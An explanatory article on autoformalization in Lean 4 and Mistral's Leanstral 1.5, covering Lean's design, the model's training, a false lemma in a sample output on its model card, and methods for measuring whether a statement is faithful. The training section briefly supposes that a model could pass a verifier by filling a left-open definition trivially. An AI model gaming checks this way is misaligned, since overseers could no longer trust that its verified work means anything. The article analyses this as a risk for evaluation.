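# Autoformalization in Mistral's Leanstral 1.5

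## Lean 4 and the task of translating mathematics into it

Lean 4 is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. On June 30, 2026, the French company Mistral AI released Leanstral 1.5, an open-weight language model (anyone can download its parameters) for work in Lean 4. The model's documentation page, *Leanstral 1.5*, describes it as optimised for theorem proving and for autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics or program requirements into a formal language.

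Mathematicians leave out proof steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof assistant is a program that doesn't allow such gaps. The user writes the statement and the proof as code, and the program checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. The introduction to *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official tutorial, contrasts this with automated theorem proving, where software searches for a proof by itself, often with less assurance that the result is right. Lean is meant to combine the two approaches. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the current generation, Lean 4, had its 4.0 release in September 2023.

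### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean has a type. The notation `x : ℝ` means that x has the type "real number". Lean uses the same notation for proofs, because a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. So `h : x < 1` means that `h` is a proof that x < 1. Prop is the type of all propositions. To express a claim, one writes a term `p : Prop`, and to prove it, one writes a term `t : p` (Theorem Proving in Lean 4, *Propositions and Proofs*). A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A false statement is a type with no terms.

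According to the tutorial, this can be treated as just a coding trick. It is useful in practice because it reduces checking a proof to type-checking, which is mechanical.

Most people write tactics instead of writing proof terms by hand. Tactics are commands that transform the current goal until no goals are left. The goal is at first the statement itself, and later whatever remains to be proved. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the elaborator turns the user's code into terms of a much simpler core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that those terms obey the rules of Lean's logic. Even a complicated or faulty tactic does not endanger the result, because the kernel still has to accept the term it produces.

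*What is the kernel?*, a guide to writing a proof checker, connects this design to the "de Bruijn criterion", under which one can ignore bugs in the search for a proof and trust only the small program that checks the result. This is important for language models, which often make mistakes, because nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof. Users also don't have to rely on a single checker, since Lean now ships with five kernels and a user can require several of them to agree.

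Most of the definitions used to state mathematics in Lean come from Mathlib, its shared library. *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026) reports that Mathlib had 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors in July 2026. A translator who needs "group", "integral" or "continuous" can usually find it defined there, along with dozens of theorems about it. Where Mathlib lacks a concept, the translator has to define it, and a mistake in the definition affects every statement that uses it.

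### From English to Lean: two even numbers

Take the sentence "the sum of two even numbers is even". ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, uses it as the first example in an introduction to Lean. With the names changed, the translation is:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_two_evens
    (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : Even m)
    (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

| Code | Role | Reading |
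|---|---|---|
| `m n : ℤ` | two variables and their type | let m and n be integers |
| `hm : Even m` | hypothesis, named `hm` | suppose m is even |
| `hn : Even n` | hypothesis, named `hn` | suppose n is even |
| `Even (m + n)` | conclusion | then m + n is even |
| `sorry` | placeholder | no proof yet |

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. `Even` comes from Mathlib, where a is even if a = r + r for some r, according to LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even*, a copy of the library's documentation. Other definitions are possible. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Quantifiers and Equality* works the same example over the natural numbers with its own definition, under which a is even if a = 2 · b for some b.

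The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal, so Lean can process a statement before anyone has proved it. Lean prints a warning, but the file compiles. Compiling does test the translation, but only weakly. If the translator had written `Even m + n` without the brackets, Lean would have reported an error, because `Even m` is a proposition and an integer can't be added to it. If the translator had forgotten the line with `hn`, the file would still have compiled, although the claim would now be false (take m = 0 and n = 1).

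The proof is a separate object. These lines can replace `sorry`:

```lean
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm      -- hs : m = s + s
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn      -- ht : n = t + t
  exact ⟨s + t, by omega⟩
```

Since m is even by hypothesis, there is an integer s with m = s + s, and likewise an integer t with n = t + t. The last line gives s + t as the number whose double is m + n, and `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, proves that m + n = (s + t) + (s + t). ZIB has a wordier proof and a one-line proof that cites a library theorem. All three prove the same statement, and Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

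A `sorry` can also be in a lemma that the theorem relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor shows blue check marks beside the theorem even then. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, so an unfinished proof has `sorryAx` in its list. A finished proof normally has no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

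### Three different tasks

Someone who asks a model to "formalize this theorem" might want a translation of the statement, a translation of a proof that already exists on paper, or a new proof of a formal statement. These tasks differ in what the model receives and in how to tell whether it succeeded.

Translating a statement means going from the English sentence to the Lean code above, up to the `sorry`. This is difficult mostly because the English leaves details out. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, a set of lecture notes (Ma, 2026), uses the example that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². One possible Lean version makes explicit that n is a natural number, that counting starts from zero (so the terms are 2i + 1 for i from 0 to n − 1), and that both sides of the equation are natural numbers.

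Such choices can decide whether the claim is true. Ma's main example is the integral of sin x / x from 1 to infinity. It exists as an improper Riemann integral, the limit of integrals over longer and longer intervals, but not as a Lebesgue integral, because that would require the integral of the absolute value |sin x / x| to be finite, and it is infinite. The English sentence "The integral exists" can mean either, but a translator into Lean has to pick one. Sometimes several translations are acceptable. Ma gives three reasonable formal versions of a single claim about a Galois group, each of which leads to different library theorems for the proof.

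Translating a written proof into Lean means turning each step into something Lean accepts, which can expose problems in the original. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) translates a lemma from Lennart Ljung's standard textbook on system identification, the building of models of dynamic systems from data. The lemma gives an inverse filter that recovers random noise e from the disturbance v produced by passing e through a filter. Ljung's proof changes the order of summation in an infinite double sum. That step needs a justification, and Lean would not accept it without one.

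For example, let e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ and v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1). Then v is zero at every time, so the inverse filter returns zero instead of e. This "noise" is odd because it doubles with every step back into the past, but the lemma as printed does not exclude it. Mejari and colleagues corrected the lemma to say that, for noise of finite variance, the recovery works with probability one, though not for every possible noise sequence. They note that Lean only blocked the step until somebody explained it, and did not find the counterexample. Translating the proof therefore led to a change in the statement, which is one reason the tasks are hard to separate in practice.

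Once a statement has been translated, the next task is to prove it. The model receives the formal statement with `sorry` in place of a proof and has to replace it, usually with no written argument to follow. Lean's `comparator` tool can check the result completely, whereas no such tool exists for scoring a translation from English. `comparator` takes a "challenge" file, which holds the statement, and a "solution" file, which holds the proposed proof. It confirms that the statements in the two files match exactly, including the definitions they use, that the chosen kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends the tool for any proof that might be deceptive, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

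A formalizer is a model that writes formal statements, and a prover is a model that proves the statements it receives. A single model can do both. Autoformalization sometimes includes translating proofs as well, but here the term used alone means translating statements.

Researchers have used large language models for this task since 2022. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues asked general-purpose models to translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. The models translated 25.3% of the problems perfectly, which surprised the researchers. Training a prover on machine-translated statements also raised its success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, from 29.6% to 35.2%.

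### A program requirement is the same kind of object

All of this also applies outside mathematics. The *Dependent Type Theory* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* presents Lean's logic as a language for both mathematical assertions and hardware and software specifications. A specification is a formal statement of what a program is meant to do, and Lean can express it in the same way as the statement that a number is even.

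Suppose the requirement is "this function sorts a list", for lists of natural numbers. A first attempt might be:

```lean
def OrderedOutput (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List ℕ, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

In words: for every input list `xs`, each element of the output is less than or equal to all the elements after it. That is a correct definition of an ordered list, and the specification compiles. But consider the function that throws its input away and always returns the empty list. An empty list is ordered, so the function meets the specification, and the proof takes one line:

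```lean
theorem empty_is_ordered : OrderedOutput (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The kernel accepts this, rightly. What the specification leaves out is that the output must contain the same elements as the input:

```lean
def SortsLists (f : List ℕ → List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List ℕ, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other, so each number occurs equally often in both. Even this clause is easy to get slightly wrong. If it required only that the input and output contain the same distinct numbers, a function could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and still pass.

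People who say "sort" mean all of this but almost never spell it out, so a formalizer given the five-word requirement has to add the missing half.

### Faithful statements

A formal statement is faithful if it makes the same claim as the informal text it translates. `SortsLists` and `OrderedOutput` both compile and have no technical faults, but only `SortsLists` is faithful to the requirement.

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but nothing in Lean guarantees that the formal statement matches the informal claim. Lean's manual lists the absence of human error in the theorem statement among the assumptions that remain even after the strictest checks it describes, which use `comparator` and several kernels. Mejari and colleagues wrote their Lean code with the help of an AI assistant, Claude Code, but reviewed themselves whether the statements matched the original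 results. They advise writing each claim with `sorry` first and comparing it with the paper version symbol by symbol.

Reading the symbols may not be enough, however. If we replace ℤ (the integers) with ℚ (the rational numbers) in the theorem about even numbers, the new statement compiles, is true and easy to prove, and still reads "if m and n are even, then m + n is even". But Mathlib's definition of "a is even" requires only some r with a = r + r, and in the rationals r = a/2 always works. Every rational number is therefore "even", including 1/3, and the theorem has no content. To notice this, a reader has to look up the definition of `Even` and work out what it means for the type being used.

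## What Mistral's documents say about how Leanstral 1.5 formalizes

Mistral AI says Leanstral 1.5 is optimised for autoformalization in the one-sentence description at the top of the model's documentation page, dated June 30, 2026. The longer announcement of July 2 doesn't use the word "autoformalization" and is about proving theorems, working in Lean repositories and finding bugs in code. Neither the announcement nor the model card gives any data or tests for translating statements from English. Mistral does describe the training. It has also published an example from March, in which the previous model translated definitions from another proof assistant, and a sample output from Leanstral 1.5 that contains a false statement.

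### The model and its present status

Leanstral 1.5 has 119 billion parameters but uses only about 6.5 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. According to Mistral AI's model card on Hugging Face, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, the model uses 4 of its 128 experts for each token. It therefore needs little computation for its size, but all 119 billion parameters still have to fit in memory. Mistral's example command for running it locally splits it across four graphics processors.

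The model has a context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, of 256,000 tokens, and Mistral recommends using at most 200,000. It also accepts images, so the input could be a photographed textbook page, though Mistral shows no example of this.

Leanstral 1.5 is an update of the first Leanstral, which Mistral released on March 16, 2026. The model card lists the March weights as the base model. Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) says the new version has a better mixture of fine-tuning data and longer reasoning over long contexts. According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026), the company retired the March model on June 30, the day it released Leanstral 1.5.

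The hosted version of Leanstral 1.5 was also short-lived. On the day of release, Mistral announced that it would retire the model on September 30, 2026, and it marked the model as deprecated on September 29. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, a deprecated model works until its retirement date, after which all requests to it fail. Mistral AI's *Models Overview* now lists Leanstral 1.5 among its deprecated and retired models and lists no newer Leanstral. Mistral has not named a replacement. In October it introduced its flagship Mistral Large 4 as the foundation for a new generation of specialised models (Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*), but its model list has no Lean model from that generation. Opper, a company that resells access to models, describes a later point release in *Labs Leanstral 1.5.1*, but Mistral's changelog has no entry for it and Opper doesn't currently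 offer it.

Mistral released Leanstral 1.5's weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows anyone to use and modify them, so people who have downloaded the model can keep running it. The downloaded weights are also the better choice for testing. Leanstral 1.5 belonged to Mistral's experimental "Labs" category, and Mistral's policy lets it update such models silently at any time, so a result from the hosted service may not come from the exact version that people can download.

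### How Mistral trained it

Mistral AI says it trained Leanstral 1.5 in three stages: mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the CISPO algorithm. Mid-training usually means further training on a large amount of text from a chosen field, after general pretraining and before training on particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Either of these two stages could have included pairs of English and Lean statements, but Mistral does not say what data it used. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the score for each attempt determines how the model's parameters change.

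CISPO is short for "clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization". The Chinese company MiniMax introduced it in 2025 with its M1 model. In the standard version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage". This is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a successful proof earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

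The "clipped" part deals with a side effect of making several updates from one batch of attempts. After the first update, the current model is no longer the one that wrote them. For each token, the algorithm therefore computes a ratio r, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one, and multiplies the token's contribution by r. Very large ratios can make training unstable, so CISPO caps them at some value c. The contribution of a token is then:

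min(r, c) × advantage × gradient of the token's log-probability

Some earlier methods drop a token from the update once its ratio has moved too far. MiniMax found that this often removed rare but useful words such as "However" and "Wait", which a model uses to change course while reasoning. CISPO keeps these tokens in the update but limits their weight. This could help with long proofs, in which a model often has to abandon an approach. Mistral does not state its cap or reward values, so the numbers above only illustrate the method.

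In this formula, the reward affects training only through the advantage. If two attempts at a problem earn the same reward, the algorithm reinforces both equally, even if they differ in other ways. Whether the training encouraged faithful translation therefore depends on what earned a reward. Mistral describes two settings where the model could earn rewards.

In the multiturn environment, the model receives a theorem statement and must either prove it or disprove it by proving its negation. The model submits a proof, Lean's compiler returns its error messages, and the model revises and resubmits the proof. This continues until a proof compiles, which counts as success, or until the model has used up its budget.

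The task supplies the statement to be proved. If that statement were the theorem about even rational numbers, which is true but has no content, a proof would compile and count as a success, just as a proof of the integer version would.

The option to disprove gives the model practice with one kind of bad translation. If a translator forgets a hypothesis, the resulting theorem may be false, and the model can succeed by disproving it. But the model doesn't have to work out what the translator meant or write a better statement.

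The code-agent environment is closer to the way people use Lean. The model works in an ordinary file system, edits files, runs shell commands and queries the Lean language server, which gives a text editor the current goal, the location of errors and the types of expressions. The model might have to finish the incomplete proofs in a repository or build auxiliary lemmas. Some of these tasks are too long for the context window, so the model learns to continue after "compaction", in which a shorter version replaces the earlier part of the session. At the end, Mistral's version of the tool SafeVerify checks the work against a list of target theorems.

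In this environment, the model writes its own formal statement for each auxiliary lemma. But these lemmas usually have no English original to misrepresent. They only have to be provable and help prove the target.

Definitions could be more of a problem. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the manual for a version of the tool under Mistral's name, if the target file leaves a definition open with `sorry`, the model may fill in any body of the right type. If a task left open the definition of a sorted list, the model could define every list as sorted and still pass, unless one of the target theorems ruled that out. Mistral does not say whether its training included tasks like this, or whether it used this exact version of the tool.

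Mistral says both rewards are for proving targets that the model is given, and it describes no reward for a faithful translation. The compiler couldn't provide one, because it checks only the Lean code. Rewarding faithfulness would require a separate check of meaning, such as a second language model that compares the English with the Lean.

The training may still have improved translation. Earlier stages may have included it, and a model that has fixed thousands of compiler errors in proofs has probably also become better at writing statements that compile, because many of the errors are the same, such as a wrong type, a missing import, or a library name that doesn't exist. It is much less clear why this practice would help a model notice when a statement compiles but differs in meaning from the original.

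FLTEval, one of Mistral's own benchmarks, comes close to testing formalization. It uses pull requests (proposed code changes) from the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. When Mistral announced the first Leanstral, it wrote that the tasks include correctly defining new mathematical concepts, an important part of formalization, as well as completing the proofs. But Mistral reports a single score for each model and does not explain how it decides that a definition is correct, so the results don't show how well the model writes definitions.

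### From a request to a Lean file

Mistral recommends using Leanstral through Mistral Vibe, its command-line coding agent. The command `/leanstall` adds the Lean mode, and `vibe --agent lean` starts it. Mistral advises running it from a Lean project's directory in a code editor's terminal, where the user can see the files next to the conversation. It also recommends lean-lsp-mcp, a connector that lets an agent query the Lean language server. People who run the model on their own server can connect Vibe to it with a short configuration file, which is the only remaining option after the planned end of the hosted version.

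The user asks for a formalization in ordinary language, without a special command, as in "State in Lean that the sum of two even integers is even, and leave the proof as `sorry`." The agent writes a draft to a file and compiles it with Lean. If the draft contains a type error, such as `Even m + n` instead of `Even (m + n)`, Lean reports the error and the agent corrects the line. The agent repeats these steps until the file compiles.

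At that point the compiler gives no further feedback. If the agent had written ℚ instead of ℤ, the first draft would have compiled and the agent would have received no message. The user can still intervene, because Vibe asks the user to approve the model's changes unless it was started with the `--yolo` option, which Mistral marks with a warning to be careful. If the user approves a change without reading the statement, nothing in this process compares the statement with the English.

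Mistral's most detailed example of a translation comes from the March announcement, so it concerns the first Leanstral. Mistral AI took a set of definitions from a Princeton course page, written for the proof assistant Rocq, and asked the model to convert them to Lean. They describe a small programming language with assignments, conditionals and loops. The central definition is a relation called `ceval`, where `ceval c s t` means that the command c, run in state s, ends in state t. (A state records the value of every variable.)

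The Lean version defines this relation with seven rules. The command that does nothing, assignment, and running two commands in sequence have one rule each, while conditionals and loops have two each. Under the rule for sequences, if the first command leads from s to t and the second from t to u, then the two together lead from s to u. The model also defined the notation `c / s ⇒ t` for the relation.

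Mistral then gave the model the Rocq statement of a theorem without its proof. The theorem is about `plus2`, a program that adds 2 to the variable X. The model translated the statement and proved it. With other variable names, the Lean statement is:

```lean
theorem plus2_spec (s t : state) (n : Nat)
    (before : s "X" = n)
    (run : plus2 / s ⇒ t) :
    t "X" = n + 2
```

This means that if X has the value n in state s, and running `plus2` from s ends in state t, then X has the value n + 2 in t.

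This result is useful for anyone who wants to move a library from Rocq to Lean. It is weaker evidence about autoformalization, because the source was already formal. The Rocq file already specified what a state is, which type n has and what it means to run a program, so the translator had very few decisions to make of the kind required by the English sentence about the integral of sin x / x. Mistral also picked the example itself and reports only this one.

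The theorem also shows why a user should read even a good translation closely. It covers only runs that end. A program that loops forever has no final state t, so the hypothesis `run` is never true and the theorem holds trivially, whatever its conclusion about X. This makes no difference for `plus2`, because a single assignment always finishes. But if a user wants a specification that requires a program with a loop to finish, a theorem of the same form would leave that requirement out.

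### A false lemma on the model card

The model card has a sample output from Leanstral 1.5. The prompt is to define "the transition rules" of a state machine as an inductive proposition, a relation given by a list of rules. The prompt doesn't include the transition rules themselves, so the model uses its own example, a counter that holds a natural number.

In its first attempt, the counter can go from s to s + 1 or from s to 2s, with an extra rule that takes 0 to 0. The model then tries to prove that every positive number is reachable from 0. The proof breaks off with the comment "Wait, this is messy...". The model puts this down to "simplification issues" and proposes a simpler definition:

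```lean
inductive CounterTrans : ℕ → ℕ → Prop
  | valid : ∀ n, CounterTrans n (n + 1)
```

The relation has a single rule, which leads from n to n + 1. For this counter, the model offers the following lemma, with a comment that the proof is now trivial by induction. As printed on the card, the lemma has no proof at all, so `sorry` stands in for it here:

```lean
lemma reach_positive : ∀ n > 0, CounterTrans 0 n := by
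  sorry
```

With the `sorry`, this compiles, but the lemma is false. `CounterTrans 0 n` means that a single step leads from 0 to n, and a single step from 0 leads only to 1, so the lemma fails at n = 2. The English claim is true, since a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one will reach any positive number. The first attempt had the same fault, because none of its three rules leads from 0 to 2 in one step. The model treated this error in the statement as a difficulty in the proof and repeated it in the new version.

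It is easy to see why induction looks as if it should work. If the counter can get from 0 to n, then one more step takes it to n + 1. That argument joins two journeys together, however, and `CounterTrans` has no rule for joining them. Mathematicians call the relation that does allow this the transitive closure, and in Lean it is `Relation.TransGen`. `Relation.TransGen CounterTrans 0 n` means that a chain of one or more steps leads from 0 to n. With this change the lemma expresses the English claim, and the induction goes through:

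```lean
theorem reach_positive_fixed :
    ∀ n > 0, Relation.TransGen CounterTrans 0 n := by
  intro n hn
  induction n with
  | zero => omega
  | succ k ih =>
    rcases Nat.eq_zero_or_pos k with rfl | hk
    · exact Relation.TransGen.single (CounterTrans.valid 0)
    · exact Relation.TransGen.tail (ih hk) (CounterTrans.valid k)
```

The case n = 0 can't occur because n is positive. A single step reaches 1. To reach k + 1 for a positive k, the proof takes the chain to k, which exists by the induction hypothesis `ih`, and adds one step.

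We can't tell from one sample how often Leanstral 1.5 makes such mistakes. The model also wrote this sample without tools, so it couldn't compile its code or see the remaining goal, as it can in Vibe. In the card's next example, Mistral AI gives the model a tool for running Lean code, and the model calls it when asked to check a program.

Compiling alone would not have exposed the false lemma. An attempt to prove it would have got stuck, which is a hint but no more than that, because provers also get stuck on true statements. An attempt to disprove it settles the matter in a few lines:

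```lean
theorem one_step {a b : ℕ} (h : CounterTrans a b) : b = a + 1 := by
  cases h
  rfl

theorem reach_positive_is_false : ¬ ∀ n > 0, CounterTrans 0 n := by
  intro h
  have h2 := one_step (h 2 (by omega))   -- h2 : 2 = 0 + 1
  omega
```

The first theorem states that every step adds exactly one. The second disproves the lemma by setting n = 2, which gives the false equation 2 = 0 + 1. Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 on this kind of task in the multiturn environment, and also had it try to prove negations when it searched Rust programs for bugs. A user can therefore ask the model to try to disprove each new statement before anyone spends time proving it.

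A disproof is possible only if the mistranslation is false. Suppose the model had instead written `∀ n > 0, ∃ m, CounterTrans m n`, which means that every positive number is one step away from some number. This is true and has a short proof, since m = n − 1 always works. Lean would accept the proof and any attempted disproof would fail, but the theorem would not show whether the counter can get from 0 to 2.

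## How faithfulness is defined and measured

The counter lemma on Mistral's model card was false, so a short disproof exposed it. An unfaithful statement can also be true, and recognising one requires a criterion for when a formal statement makes the same claim as its source. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) defines the task with this criterion as a parameter, and notes that it is hard to specify because informal language is ambiguous. Researchers have used criteria ranging from successful compilation to restricted kinds of logical equivalence, and a statement that meets one can fail another.

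### How a compiling statement can be wrong

The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compare three Lean versions of it, all of which compile. With other names, version (A) is:

```lean
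theorem extreme_value {K : Set ℝ} {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The conclusion is that K has a point x where f is at least as large as at every point y of K. Version (B) leaves out the hypothesis `nonempty`. It is false, because the empty set is compact and has no point x to offer. Version (C) keeps all the hypotheses and swaps the two quantifiers in the conclusion:

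```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

In (C), x may depend on y, so x = y always works. (C) therefore holds for any function on any set, whether or not the function has a maximum.

Only (A) is faithful, yet (B) is closest to the English sentence, which omits the requirement that the set be nonempty. Mathematicians take this requirement for granted, so a word-for-word comparison can favour the wrong version.

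A translator can also add a hypothesis that the source does not imply, for instance that f is differentiable. The theorem stays true but covers fewer functions. Or the translator changes the domain, as in the theorem about "even" rational numbers. Some changes of domain make the hypotheses contradictory. Here is "the square of a negative integer is positive" with ℕ in place of ℤ:

```lean
theorem neg_sq_pos (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 0 < n ^ 2 :=
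  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The theorem is vacuous because no natural number is less than 0. The proof doesn't use squares and would also work if the conclusion were 1 = 2.

Lean's treatment of undefined values can also change the meaning of statements that look right. A Lean function has to return a result for every input of the right type, so x / 0 equals 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, which makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. This is consistent, and it lets people write a fraction without first proving that the denominator is nonzero. But the claim that 1/x is never 0 for a real number x is false in Lean, because 1/0 equals 0. Over the natural numbers, x − 5 = 0 has six solutions, 0 to 5. The usual repair is to add a hypothesis such as x ≠ 0, or to do the subtraction in the integers.

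An attempted disproof would catch (B) and the claim about 1/x. It would not catch (C), the extra hypothesis, or the negative natural number, because all three give true theorems.

### Compilation, text similarity and language models

Compilation is the cheapest test, since it needs nothing but Lean. Mohammad and Sheikh measured how little it catches. They took correct pairs of English and Lean statements, altered some of the Lean by fixed rules, and built a benchmark of more than 2,000 pairs. They then compared several methods at settings where each wrongly flags about 3% of the faithful statements or fewer. Compilation caught 11.4% of the altered statements. Trying to prove each statement, and flagging those without a proof, caught 41.2%. (Their abstract gives 41.2% as the figure for compilation, but in their results it belongs to the proof attempts.)

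BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words that a candidate shares with a reference, here a Lean statement that somebody has already checked. It caught 30.1%. Versions (A) and (C) score as very similar because they contain the same symbols in a slightly different order. Renaming the variables in (A) lowers its score without changing its meaning. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) proposes comparing the syntax trees of the two statements instead, with a smaller penalty for harmless edits such as renaming a variable. But GTED still measures a degree of similarity, and a small edit can completely change what a theorem means.

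Back-translation needs no reference. A model translates the Lean statement into English, which is then compared with the source. This method caught 58.9% of the altered statements. It is weakest where Lean code reads like the source but means something else. For example, if m is a rational number, a model that translates `Even m` as "m is even" will reproduce the original sentence exactly. An LLM judge, which reads the English and the Lean together, caught 63.3%. Both methods did worst on errors in types, catching only about 40% of them.

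Mohammad and Sheikh's own method caught 89.6%. It generates consequences that the English claim should or should not have, and checks in Lean whether the candidate has them. One of their examples reveals a bigger gap than they describe, because the method passes a false statement as faithful to a true one. The source claim is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. The candidate makes this claim about monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. The change makes the claim false, although Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a matter of convention. One counterexample is the map from the natural numbers under addition to {0, 1} under maximum that sends 0 to 0 and everything else to 1. Its kernel is trivial because only 0 goes to 0, but it is not injective.

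Errors made by fixed rules may also be easier or harder to spot than models' errors. Two studies compared measures with experts' verdicts on real model output. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 200 translations of undergraduate exercises. *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used longer problems, from postgraduate to research level, for which AI agents wrote both the statement and a proof. In the table, precision is the share of accepted statements that the experts considered faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the measure accepted.

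| Measure | Precision, Liu and colleagues | Recall, Liu and colleagues | Precision, Han and colleagues | Recall, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 35% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| BLEU | 63% | 24% | 23% | 67% |
| LLM judges | 71% | 86% | 24% | 9% |
| Equivalence with a reference | 100% | 73% | 40% | 19% |

Every statement in both samples compiled, so the precision of compilation as a test of faithfulness equals the share of statements that are faithful. For the harder problems, only 18% of the statements were faithful, even though Lean had accepted a proof of every one.

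The first study used 16 votes from one 2024 model, DeepSeek-V2.5, as its LLM judge. Another model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-20B, had a precision of only 40%. The second study used nine votes from three 2026 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4), which rejected nearly every statement, including 91% of the faithful ones. They agreed with the experts in 78.5% of cases, less than the roughly 82% that rejecting every statement would have given.

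Judges can also be too lenient. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 50 small changes of meaning, such as replacing "group" with "commutative group" in a hypothesis. LeanScorer, a judge that scores the parts of a statement and then combines the scores, accepted 42% of the changed versions. The unchanged parts could outweigh the changed one in the combined score.

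### Why logical equivalence accepts too much

If a trusted reference P exists, it seems natural to ask Lean whether the candidate Q is equivalent to it. A faithful candidate can look quite different from P, but each should imply the other. The trouble is that the test accepts any two theorems:

```lean
theorem any_two_theorems {P Q : Prop} (hp : P) (hq : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
  ⟨fun _ => hq, fun _ => hp⟩
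```

A proof of "P implies Q" is a function, so if we already have a proof of Q, `hq`, the function can ignore its input and return `hq`. A proof of P gives the other direction in the same way. Any two statements we have proved are therefore equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". Yu and colleagues use 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, both of which now have proofs in Lean.

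Once a prover can prove P, Q is provably equivalent to P exactly when Q is provable. The test therefore rejects version (B) of the extreme value theorem, which is false, and accepts (C), which is true. Mohammad and Sheikh's formal definition has the same problem. They count a candidate as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept, so (C) qualifies.

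This problem is barely noticeable with a weak prover. Such a prover can't prove Fermat's Last Theorem from scratch, so the verdict is correct only because the prover is too weak to find the equivalence. A better prover finds more of these equivalences, which makes the test worse.

Lean has a much stricter notion, definitional equality, under which two expressions are equal if computing and unfolding definitions makes them the same. If n is a natural number, then n + 0 is definitionally equal to n, but 0 + n is not. This test rejects too many faithful candidates, and only 11% of those in Liu and colleagues' sample passed it.

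### BEq and BEq+

Liu and colleagues designed BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) to lie between these extremes. To test whether the candidate follows from the reference, BEq states the reference as a theorem with `sorry` for its proof, then searches for a proof of the candidate. It first runs the tactic `exact?`, which looks for a single fact that closes the goal. If that fails, a language model writes several attempts using only eleven tactics, for steps such as introducing variables, applying a known fact or rewriting with an equation. More powerful tactics such as `omega` are excluded. A proof counts only if it uses the reference, and BEq accepts the pair only if the search also succeeds in the other direction.

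One of their examples is the theorem that a finite group of even order has an element other than the identity that is its own inverse. The hypothesis is `Even (card G)` in the reference and `Fintype.card G % 2 = 0` in the candidate. You can prove either version from the other by converting the hypothesis and applying the theorem, whereas proving the candidate from scratch would require an argument about groups.

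Because of these restrictions, BEq missed 19 of the 70 faithful pairs in the sample of 200, though every pair it accepted was faithful. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ, so the 19 pairs are unresolved, but a benchmark score counts them as wrong.

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, replaced the language model with a fixed sequence of tactics that runs on an ordinary processor. In this version, called BEq+, one strategy matches the conclusions of the two statements and then tries to derive the hypotheses of one from those of the other. To test it, they published ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 candidates with their English sources, reference statements and human labels, of which 1,142 are labeled faithful. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%. Its recall was 62.5% for references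 under 115 characters and 29.6% for those over 165.

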